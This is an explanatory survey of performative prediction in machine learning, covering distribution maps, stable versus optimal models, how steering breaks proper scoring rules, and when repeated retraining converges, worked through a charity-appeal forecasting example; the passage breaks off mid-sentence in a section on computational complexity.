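# Performative and Stateful Prediction: Theory for Outputs That Change What They Are Scored On

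## What does it mean for a prediction to change what it is scored on?

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the outcomes used to score them. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that carries out an act. Saying "I apologize", for example, is itself an apology. A forecast can similarly affect the event it predicts. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, whereas a rumour that a bank is insolvent can ruin a sound bank by making depositors withdraw their money.

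### An assumption in ordinary machine learning

Supervised learning, the usual way to build a predictive model, starts from past examples that each pair some features (a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history) with a known outcome (whether the applicant defaulted). The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss, usually using the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and training repeats that step many times.

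The method assumes that the examples and the cases the model is later used on all come from one fixed probability distribution. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) call this a "static description of the world" in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*. It suits predictions about comets much better than predictions about loans.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, opens with a bank that scores loan applicants by their risk of default. When the model predicts a high risk, the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The model learned from records of borrowers who paid the old rates, and people default more often under the new ones, so its predicted risks are now too low, even though the predictions moved outcomes in the predicted direction. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the bank might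 fix this with a separate prediction for each interest rate. They think it is harder to fix a second effect, in which applicants learn which features the model uses and change their payment patterns to suit it, so the correlations in the old records stop holding.

A traffic forecast can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose thousands of drivers are leaving a concert while an accident blocks part of the main road. A navigation app predicts that a small country road will be faster, many of the drivers take it, and the country road jams. The forecast may have been accurate for the traffic at the time, but it turned out wrong because so many drivers followed it.

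More data of the old kind would not help in either case. Engineers call a change in the data a distribution shift and usually handle it by retraining the model on newer examples. Here the model causes the shift, so a retrained model will cause another one.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction moves the outcome towards itself, and a self-defeating (or self-negating) one moves it away. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each from hospitals. A model that predicts a patient's death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A model that predicts a patient's return to hospital soon after discharge can trigger follow-up care, after which the patient stays well. When predictions have effects like these, accuracy can be a very poor measure of usefulness. The mortality model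 looks accurate and the readmission model looks inaccurate, although the readmission model is the one that helped a patient.

Sociologists use the term more narrowly. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a false belief that then makes itself true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened, as when depositors conclude that the bank was unsound all along. The machine learning literature requires only that the prediction changed the outcome, not that anyone started with a false belief or misunderstood the cause.

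A forecaster's influence is easy to miss, because a record of correct forecasts looks the same whether the forecaster anticipated the outcomes or helped cause them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows mathematically that a predictor can shape outcomes so that they behave exactly like draws from its own forecasts, leaving no trace of its influence in the data. To detect influence, someone has to vary the prediction and see whether the outcome changes. Biggs describes a classic experiment of this kind, in which researchers told teachers that randomly chosen students had high potential, then compared those students with their classmates at the end of the year.

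When a forecast affects the event it predicts, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show this with a stylised epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong. There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, construct a bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if a newspaper published it.

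### The distribution map and performative risk

Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with a function called the distribution map. It takes a model's parameters θ and gives D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. For the bank, the map gives one distribution of borrowers and defaults under a strict model and another under a lenient one. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, the problem reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

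The natural measure of a model is then its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ)

Here z is an example (features and outcome together), ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over examples from D(θ). The parameters θ appear in both the loss and the distribution, so changing the model changes both its predictions and the data they are scored on. "The best model" can therefore mean either a stable model, which is best for the data it has produced, or an optimal model, which does best when its effect on the data is also counted.

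The basic framework is deliberately simplified. It treats the response to each model as fixed, regardless of which models came before, an assumption that stateful versions of the theory drop. It also leaves out the cause of the response. D(θ) describes only the resulting data, whether borrowers are gaming the score or struggling with higher payments.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a charity appeal will reach its target. A higher forecast attracts more donors, so the appeal succeeds with probability q = 0.6 + 0.2p. A forecast of 0 leaves the chance at 0.6, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 0.8. The forecast has some influence on the outcome, but the outcome depends mostly on other things.

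### What a proper score assumes

Forecasts of this kind need a loss suited to probabilities. The squared score, or Brier score, is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A report of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. When the event has true probability q, the average cost works out to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error. The term q(1 − q) is the event's unpredictability, which is largest for a fair coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the error, and an honest report, p = q, makes it zero. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one.

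*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property in 1956. Boeken and colleagues point out that McCarthy's paper assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. The property depends on this assumption.

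Without that condition, q changes with p, so the forecaster influences both. If the forecaster of the charity appeal reports 0.6, the chance of success becomes 0.72 and the average loss is 0.216. If the forecaster reports 0.7 instead and the chance stays at 0.72, the loss falls to 0.202 because 0.7 is closer to 0.72. But the higher report also raises the chance to 0.74, which makes the event a little more predictable and reduces the loss further, to 0.194. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the fall to 0.202 learning and the further fall to 0.194 steering. Standard theory doesn't include steering because it assumes that the forecast can't change the distribution.

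Many current systems also learn by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards in place of correct answers. The system takes actions and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one run from a starting state to a final score, which the algorithm uses to compute an update. Perdomo and colleagues observe that any performative prediction problem can be framed as reinforcement learning, with the choice of model as the action. They prefer the narrower framework of performative prediction because the reinforcement learning framework ignores useful structure. For example, a bank that deploys a model sees the borrowers and defaults that follow, and can learn far more from them than from a single reward.

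### When the outcome responds

Whether any of this affects training depends on timing, and there are three cases to keep apart.

Sometimes the outcome is fixed before the model in training produces its output. A model trained on ten-year-old loan records cannot change whether those borrowers repaid. The distribution of outcomes does not depend on the prediction, so McCarthy's condition holds and a proper score rewards honesty. A forecast of a future event can also leave the outcome unaffected if nobody who could affect the event sees the forecast. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani called such forecasts "private" and used "public" for forecasts that people can act on.

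In the standard setting of performative prediction, by contrast, the outcome responds to the deployed model between training rounds. The bank deploys a model, borrowers react, the bank collects new records, and the next model trains on those. The length of a round varies widely. Kehrenberg and colleagues estimate that traffic settles within hours of a change in an app's recommended routes, while loan applicants may need years to work out what a new model rewards. The developer also chooses how often to deploy. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic distinguish a greedy schedule, which releases the model after every update, from a lazy one, which releases it only periodically.

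An outcome can also respond to a single output and resolve before that output is scored. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, readers see the newspaper's forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money, which affects the outcome used to score the forecast. The charity appeal works the same way if it closes before the training algorithm scores p. Perdomo describes this kind of response mathematically as outcome performativity. The prediction leaves the features unchanged, but the outcome depends on both the features and the revealed prediction.

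Outcome performativity does not determine when the response to a prediction arrives, though. Some American school districts predict which students will fail to graduate and give extra help to those at risk, so a student's score can change that student's chances of graduating. If a district uses this year's graduates to train next year's model, the response arrives between rounds, as data for a successor. If the district instead waits until graduation and scores the prediction that led to the extra help as part of the same training run, the response falls inside the episode, even though the students and the help are the same.

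The boundary is less clear when rounds are very short. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner analyse a procedure that deploys a model, draws one example from the resulting distribution, updates the model on it and deploys again. Each example therefore reflects the model it is used to update. Timing alone does not determine whether the update credits the model for influencing the example, because that depends on the training rule.

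### Where the theory came from

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, replied separately in 1954, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. They showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, without sudden jumps, at least one forecast comes true after publication. For the charity appeal, that forecast is 0.75, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. The result does not apply to the stylised epidemic, because policy there flips at one half. The 1954 argument answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but as Perdomo notes, it proves only that such a forecast exists and gives no efficient way to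 find it.

Sociologists have also asked whether economic theories change the outcomes they predict. The standard example is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which became accurate partly because traders used it, according to MacKenzie and Millo. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts MacKenzie's distinction between models that people merely use, models whose use changes behaviour, and models whose use makes the world resemble them. Only the third kind is self-fulfilling, but a deployed prediction system can spoil its own training data without being of that kind.

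Computer science came to the problem by studying how people game classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school. If a school used this number in admissions, parents would soon buy books that nobody read. The paper models this as a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other, after seeing it, may alter the features at a cost. The classifier's designer has to plan for that response. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this game is a special case of their framework. In the game's usual form, the features change but the true label does not, so it covers the unread books but not the case where a loan's interest rate causes the default.

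Their paper, which first appeared in 2020, connected these ideas to the standard mathematics of machine learning. It also shifted the focus from Morgenstern's single central forecast about a whole economy to the many individual predictions a deployed model makes, each of which can affect the person it is about.

The literature has grown quickly since. Fybish and Susnjak searched for it in May 2025, found 724 results and kept 84 works after screening. Their search required the word "performative", so it probably missed related research under other names. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* criticizes the field for looking for an equilibrium. It argues that performativity is a condition of all applied machine learning and calls for continuing institutional attention. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured a distribution map by deploying a series of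 models in the real world and recording how each one changed the data. Experiments in this literature use invented distributions, or real datasets with an invented response added.

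## How does a stable prediction differ from an optimal one?

Perdomo and colleagues defined stability and optimality by separating a model's predictions from its effect on the data. Their decoupled performative risk is the loss of one model on the data that another model produces:

DPR(θ, θ') = E[ℓ(z; θ')], with z ~ D(θ)

Here θ is the deployed model, which shapes the data, and θ' is the model that makes the predictions. For example, a bank could measure the loss of a new credit model θ' on borrowers who paid the rates set by the old model θ. If θ' and θ are the same model, the expected loss is the ordinary performative risk.

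A model θ_S is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ_S produces:

DPR(θ_S, θ_S) ≤ DPR(θ_S, θ') for every θ'

A model θ_O is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on its own data:

DPR(θ_O, θ_O) ≤ DPR(θ', θ') for every θ'

The test for stability compares predictions on fixed data, while the test for optimality lets the data change with the predictions. If deployment doesn't affect the data, the two tests are the same.

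Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe checking it by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether it beats the current one. No similar check works for optimality, because data from one deployment generally don't show how a different model would perform if it were deployed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and can't tell whether their ideas would hold up elsewhere.

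### The charity appeal in full

The charity appeal, which succeeds with probability q = 0.6 + 0.2p after a forecast of p, is a special case of an example from Perdomo and colleagues in which a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. A number μ sets the coin's baseline bias, a number ε sets how strongly the forecast affects it, and a feature X, either 1 or −1, sets the direction of both effects. With μ = ε = 0.2 and X = 1, the coin follows the same formula as the appeal.

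A stable report scores best when the data it produces are held fixed. On fixed data, the best report is the true probability, so a stable report must equal the probability it produces. For the appeal, the stable report is 0.75, and its average loss is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

To find the optimal report, let q change with p. Putting q = 0.6 + 0.2p into the average loss gives

PR(p) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.6p² − p + 0.6

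This is lowest at p = 1/1.2, or about 0.833. The true probability is then 0.767 and the loss is 0.1833.

| Report p | True probability q | Error (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.0144 | 0.2016 | 0.2160 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.833 (optimal) | 0.767 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |

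The optimal report overstates the chance of success by almost seven percentage points, yet it scores better than the perfectly accurate one. If the forecaster raises the report from 0.75 by a small amount δ, the error grows by 0.64δ², while the unpredictability falls by slightly more than 0.1δ. When δ is small, δ² is far smaller than δ, so the exaggeration reduces unpredictability by more than it increases error. The same is true of any stable report in an example like this, unless the forecast has no influence or the stable probability is exactly one half, where a small shift in the event's probability barely changes the unpredictability.

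The optimal report isn't stable. When a forecaster reports 0.833, 76.7% of appeals succeed, and on those records a report of 0.767 would have had a lower loss, 0.1789. But if the forecaster switches to 0.767, the chance of success drops to 0.753 and the loss is 0.186, which is higher than the loss from reporting 0.833.

In this example the stable report is also a fixed-point prediction, meaning it equals the event's true probability, because the forecaster can report any probability and the squared score is proper. If the forecaster had to give one number for many different appeals, a stable report could be wrong about every one of them, as long as no other single number scored better.

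The economists who studied public forecasts in 1954 didn't need to distinguish stable predictions from optimal ones, because they treated the outcome as an exact function of the forecast. A correct forecast therefore had zero loss, and no other forecast could do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the difference between stable and optimal predictions in machine learning to models that can't represent every possible prediction. Uncertain outcomes can also cause a difference. In the charity appeal, the stable and optimal predictions differ even without that limit on the model, because each appeal's outcome remains uncertain even when the predicted probability is exactly right.

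### How far apart they can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

The left side is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. The right side has three ingredients:

- ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The paper measures this movement with the earth mover's distance, which treats a distribution as a pile of earth and asks how far, on average, someone would have to carry it to form the other pile.
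- L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in an example, with the model held fixed.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters change. A loss with a large γ quickly gets worse as a model moves away from the best one.

The proof bounds the distance d between the stable and optimal models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d², because the loss curves upward away from the stable model. Moving from those data to the optimal model's own data can lower its loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's loss on its own data can be no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data, so Lεd must be at least (γ/2)d², which means that d is at most 2Lε/γ.

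For the charity appeal, ε = 0.2 and γ = 2. Changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes the squared loss by at most 1, so L = 1. The limit is therefore 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083.

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex (γ > 0) for every example. That holds for a squared score on a single reported number, but generally not for a neural network's loss as a function of its parameters. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a stable model exists. In the stylised epidemic, where any forecast above one half prevents the infections it predicts, no forecast is stable. A forecast of 0.5 is still optimal, because it has a loss of 0.25 and every other forecast has a higher loss.

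### Why performative risk can be concave

A convex curve bends upward like a bowl, so going downhill leads to the lowest point. A concave curve bends downward like a dome, and its lowest points are at the edges. The squared loss is always convex when the data are held fixed, but performative risk can be concave, even when the data respond smoothly to the prediction.

Suppose that q = a + εp, where a is a constant. The average squared loss is p² − 2pq + q. If q is fixed, the only squared term is p², so the loss plotted against p is a bowl. If q rises with p, −2pq contributes −2εp², and the squared term becomes (1 − 2ε)p². For the charity appeal this is 0.6p², which gives a shallower bowl. The curve becomes a straight line when ε reaches one half and a dome when ε is larger.

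Suppose a second charity has donors who respond more strongly, so that q = 0.2 + 0.6p. The stable report is 0.5, which is perfectly accurate and has a loss of 0.25. But the performative risk is now 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is highest at p = 0.5, so any other report would have a lower loss. The two best reports are 0 and 1. Each has a loss of 0.2, because the appeal succeeds 80% of the time after a report of 1 and fails 80% of the time after a report of 0.

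Miller and colleagues constructed a more extreme case. The data always take the value z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where β is how strongly the loss's gradient depends on the data. Substituting for z gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². The only stable model is θ = 0, except when ε = γ/β. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the risk is highest at θ = 0, so the stable model is the worst one available. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.6, the risk is −0.1θ². If θ can be anything between −10 and 10, the stable model's risk is 10 higher than the best model's, and if the range is ten times as wide, it is 1,000 higher. The distance limit doesn't help here, because it is larger than the distance from zero to the edge of the allowed range.

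The example proves that a stable model can be bad even when the loss is well behaved, but the size of the gap between the stable and optimal models depends on a loss that can fall without limit. With a squared score, the gap can't exceed 0.25, because an accurate forecast never loses more than 0.25 on average and no forecast can lose less than zero. The gap can come close to 0.25 if the event almost entirely follows the forecast.

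Miller and colleagues also showed that performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), provided that a blend of two models doesn't produce worse data than a mixture of the data from each. This threshold is half the one below which repeated retraining is sure to reach a stable model, so when ε is between the two, retraining can settle on the worst model. Some problems stay convex however strongly the model influences the data. In one of their examples, predicting a large election margin discourages people from voting, which shifts the margin by an amount proportional to the model's parameters. In *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) limit the direction of the data's response instead of its strength. They prove convexity for a class of problems where more accurate classifiers make the data harder to classify.

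### Leaders and mutual best responses

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and responds, so a good leader works out the response to each possible move before choosing one. Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification, where people alter their features to get a better result from a published classifier, the leader's best choice is the performatively optimal model. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) extends the comparison to any problem where D(θ) can be interpreted as someone's best response to θ.

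Stability corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where each player's choice is the best response to the other's. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves this equivalence for its own version of the problem, in which an optimizer makes a decision and an agent reacts to it.

When the school that uses the number of books at home in its admissions is at a stable point, its rule is best for the books families now own, and families have bought the number that is best for them under that rule. Neither side gains by changing alone. A school that acts as leader considers how many books families would buy under each possible rule, and may give books little weight so that few families buy them to improve their chances of admission. The leader never does worse than at the stable point, since it could always announce the stable rule and get the same response.

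The comparison is exact only when the people who respond are pursuing a goal. Donors who give more after a hopeful forecast might be acting out of excitement instead, but the definitions of stability and optimality still apply to them.

### Who has the power to steer

How much a forecaster can gain by anticipating people's response depends on how much the forecaster can influence them. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. If a forecaster currently reports 0.75 for the charity appeal, switching to 0 would change the chance of success the most, lowering it by 0.15.

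A firm that trains only on existing data does worse than the optimum by at most 4LP, where P is its performative power and L is the same as in the distance limit. A firm with no power therefore gains nothing from steering. This bound is less informative for a firm with moderate power. For the charity forecaster, the bound is 0.6, while the actual gap is about 0.004.

Hardt and colleagues compare a powerless firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. A firm with power resembles a price maker. For example, a video platform could reward creators for making very similar videos each time, which would make the videos' popularity easier to predict. It could also recommend addictive videos to keep viewers watching.

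Competition moves forecasts from the optimal report towards the stable one. In one model, firms share the same population equally and each accounts for its own influence. As the number of firms grows, their shared choice approaches a stable point, whereas firms that collude choose the optimal one. For the charity appeal, a single forecaster reports 0.833. If two forecasters each reach half of the donors and compete for the best score, both report 0.786, and with ten, each reports 0.756. These figures assume that the forecasters are equally influential and that each is scored on all the appeals, which may not be true of real markets.

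### Which one to want

Kehrenberg and colleagues call the optimal point "typically more desirable" because it has the lowest risk. Miller and colleagues also urged the field to move beyond stability. Their case is strong if the loss includes everything that matters. But a squared score doesn't include whether the outcome is good, so it rewards a forecaster for making either success or failure more certain. The second charity's forecaster, for example, does equally well by helping most appeals succeed or by making most of them fail.

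Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, studied these side effects for yes-or-no events with a squared score and a linear response. They measured a forecast's bias, which is how far it is from the true probability, and its shift, which is how far it moves that probability from its uninfluenced value. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the optimal forecast is biased towards certainty and shifts the event's probability in the same direction. The charity appeal fits their model exactly, and their formulas give the optimal report a bias of 0.067 and a shift of 0.017. Both are zero for the stable report.

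An optimal forecast does not always shift the outcome more than a stable one, however. Suppose a hopeful forecast makes donors complacent, so that q = 0.8 − 0.2p. The stable report is 0.667. The optimal report is 0.643, which slightly understates the resulting 0.671 chance of success. In the model of Tsoy and colleagues, the success rate without any influence would be 0.75, so the optimal forecast shifts the rate slightly less than the stable one does. They also compared the optimum with a naive forecaster who repeats the last observed rate, and found that the naive forecaster has both a larger bias and a larger shift when forecasts are self-defeating.

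When people respond to a model by changing their features, an optimal model can burden them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, among a broad range of assumptions about behaviour, the usual assumption of perfectly rational applicants leads to the optimal decision rules with the highest social burden, which is the effort or money qualified people must spend to be accepted. A bank that expects applicants to game its model may set a stricter standard, which honest applicants then have to meet too.

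Aiming for a stable prediction removes the reward for exaggeration, but a stable prediction can still do harm. The hospital model whose predictions of death lead doctors to withdraw treatment could be both stable and accurate. Perdomo proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions affect the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

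A problem can also have several stable or locally optimal models, with very different consequences. Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, simulated a company that repeatedly retrains a hiring model. If one group makes up less than 30% of the people hired, fewer of its members apply next time. One run started with a model that favoured the group, and another with a model that disfavoured it. After 300 rounds, both models had learned to ignore group membership, but in the run that started with the unfavourable model, few people from the group were still applying.

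When people use a published forecast to make decisions, the stable report has a clear advantage because readers can take its probability at face value, provided the forecaster can report any probability and the score is proper. The optimal report makes more sense when the loss measures real harm or expense and the forecaster has good reason to reduce it by changing what happens. A charity that cares whether its appeals succeed would do better to count successes than to minimize squared loss, which can fall when more appeals fail.

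## When does retraining reach a stable prediction?

Suppose the charity's forecaster first reports 0.5. Appeals then succeed with probability 0.7, and after enough of them the success rate in the records is about 70%. The forecaster refits to those records and reports 0.7, which raises the rate to 74%. The next reports are 0.74, 0.748 and 0.7496. Each round removes four fifths of the distance from the stable report of 0.75, so that distance falls from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

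Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. Each new model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ_t)

A model θ_S is stable if retraining returns it unchanged, so G(θ_S) = θ_S. Organisations commonly refit their models to newer data, and this leads to a stable model if retraining converges. Otherwise, an organisation can keep retraining without ever reaching one.

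### The contraction theorem

The main theorem of the 2020 paper gives conditions under which retraining converges. It makes three assumptions:

- Similar models produce similar data, which means that the sensitivity ε is finite.
- Similar examples pull the model in similar directions. The loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the example or in the parameters.
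- The best model for any given data is sharply defined. The loss is γ-strongly convex, so a small change in the data can't move its lowest point far.

For any two deployed models θ and θ', the models that retraining produces from them then satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(θ')‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ'‖

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1 and retraining is a contraction, meaning it brings any two models closer together. For the charity appeal, ε = 0.2 and β = γ = 2, so the factor is 0.2, the same rate at which the reports approached 0.75.

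The proof compares two slopes. Let f be the average loss on the data from θ, and f' the average loss on the data from θ'. Retraining finds the lowest point of each, G(θ) and G(θ'). Let r be the distance between these two points, and d the distance between θ and θ'.

1. The slope of f is zero at its own lowest point, G(θ). Since f curves upward at a rate of at least γ, its slope at G(θ'), a distance r away, must be at least γr.
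2. The slope of f' is zero at G(θ'). Any slope that f has there must therefore come from the difference between the two sets of data. Those data differ by at most εd, and each unit of difference changes the gradient by at most β, so the slope is at most βεd.
3. Together these give γr ≤ βεd, or r ≤ (εβ/γ)d.

(If the lowest point lies at the edge of the allowed range, the slope there may not be zero, but a similar argument works.) By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. So when retraining is a contraction, exactly one stable model exists.

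The speed depends heavily on the factor. Starting 0.25 away from the stable report, the charity's forecaster gets within 0.001 of it in four rounds. With a factor of 0.99, it could take about 550 rounds.

Retraining can converge even as the performative risk rises. The second charity's appeals succeed with probability 0.2 + 0.6p when it reports p, and its stable report, 0.5, has the highest performative risk of any report. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 0.6, so the reports converge. Starting from 0.9, they move to 0.74, 0.644 and 0.586, while the performative risk rises from 0.218 to 0.238, 0.246 and 0.249. Each refit lowers the loss on the existing records, but deploying the new report changes the success rate, which raises the loss by more than the refit lowered it.

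Perdomo and colleagues also studied repeated gradient descent, which requires less computation because it takes only one gradient step on the current data before redeploying. With a step size of 0.25, the charity's reports go from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.66 and 0.696, again approaching 0.75. They approach this stable value rather than the optimal one, 0.833, because each gradient step treats the data as fixed. Convergence is guaranteed only for somewhat weaker influence than full retraining allows, since ε must be below γ/(β + γ) even with tiny steps.

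These results assume that the forecaster sees the whole distribution. The paper proves that retraining on finite samples also gets within a chosen distance δ of the stable model if ε is below γ/(2β), but the number of examples the proof requires each round grows like 1/(εδ) raised to the number of measurements per example. With eleven measurements and ε and δ both 0.1, that is about 10²² examples per round, ignoring constants.

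### What goes wrong without the assumptions

If any one of the assumptions is dropped, retraining fails on some problem. For example, the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, is smooth and convex but linear in θ. If the outcome is y = εθ, deploying any positive θ makes the outcome positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying θ = −1 makes the outcome negative, so the next model is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. The only stable model is θ = 0, and retraining never reaches it from anywhere else. A smaller ε doesn't help, because a sloping line is lowest at one end however slight the slope.

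A common remedy is to add a penalty that gives the loss curvature. With an added (γ/2)θ², each round of retraining takes θ to −(εβ/γ)θ, so θ shrinks to zero if γ is larger than εβ. But the penalty also changes which model is stable. If the charity's forecaster added p² to the squared score, retraining would converge even faster, but to a report of 0.333, when 66.7% of appeals would then succeed.

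In the paper's threshold example, the outcome is 0 if the report is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Like the stylised epidemic, this example has no stable report. Retraining under a squared score produces reports of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, because each refit matches the latest outcome and thereby causes the opposite outcome next. A tiny change in the report near one half can flip the outcome, so no finite ε bounds the outcome's sensitivity to the report. Such jumps occur whenever people act on a cutoff, as when physicians treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a set level.

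Retraining can also fail to reach a stable prediction when the outcome responds smoothly but too strongly. If the outcome is 1 + εθ and the score is the squared error, retraining changes θ to 1 + εθ. With ε = 1, the prediction grows by 1 each round and no stable prediction exists. With ε = 1.5, the stable prediction is −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75, moving further from −2 each round. A probability can't grow without bound, but it can cycle. Suppose a forecast of p is self-defeating, so that the event happens with probability 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 then alternates between 0.7 and 0.3, although 0.5 would be stable.

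The theorem covers the worst case, and retraining often does better. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using the records of 18,357 people. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by changing three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, but these changes didn't affect their chance of defaulting. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when ε was large. Repeated gradient descent also settled for small values of ε, although none of its runs met the condition in its theorem.

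Neural networks generally break the convexity assumption. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead measures sensitivity by how much the data change when the model's predictions change. This is more natural, since borrowers respond to their interest rate and not to the network's weights. With this measure, the loss only has to be strongly convex in the prediction, as the squared score is.

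### Reusing old data

Plain retraining uses only the latest data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of keeping some of the older data. In a version of the prediction-based framework, fitting each model to an equal mix of the last two datasets raises the limit on influence from 1 to about 1.155.

Retraining on the average of the last two rounds can stop the self-defeating forecast from cycling. After reports of 0.3 and 0.7, the event's frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3, so the next report is their average, 0.5. The following reports are 0.4, 0.55 and 0.525, which approach the stable report of 0.5. The older data dampen a response that overshoots, but they slow convergence when the response doesn't overshoot. For the charity appeal, the reports after 0.5 and 0.7 would be 0.72 and 0.742, compared with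 0.74 and 0.748 under plain retraining.

Khorsandi and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reusing old data in this way can help. The 2020 rate is exact for plain retraining, because on some problems the distance to the stable model shrinks by a factor of only εβ/γ per round. For methods that reuse old data, they constructed a problem on which the factor is at least εβ/(2γ), so reuse can at most halve the factor that the theory guarantees. In a simulation of credit scoring, using two datasets instead of one cut the jump in loss after each deployment by nearly half in the early rounds. Longer histories helped less and less but required more and more memory and computing time.

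### Why strong influence makes a stable model hard to find

When εβ/γ is above 1, a stable model may still exist. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one does if the loss is convex and continuous, the sensitivity is finite and the parameters must stay within a bounded region. Retraining might not find it, but a better method might.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable prediction is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, but the proof that it exists gives no quick way to find it. Solving such a problem is like following a path through an enormous network from a known starting point. The path must end somewhere, and its end is a solution, but reaching it could take an astronomical number of steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would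 solve every problem in the class quickly. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

The proof disguises other hard problems as performative prediction. Take the loss ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, and let the data be z = g(θ) for some function g. For fixed data the best model is z itself, so retraining turns θ into g(θ), and a stable model is a point that g leaves where it is. Finding such a fixed point can be very hard for a general continuous function T. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore choose

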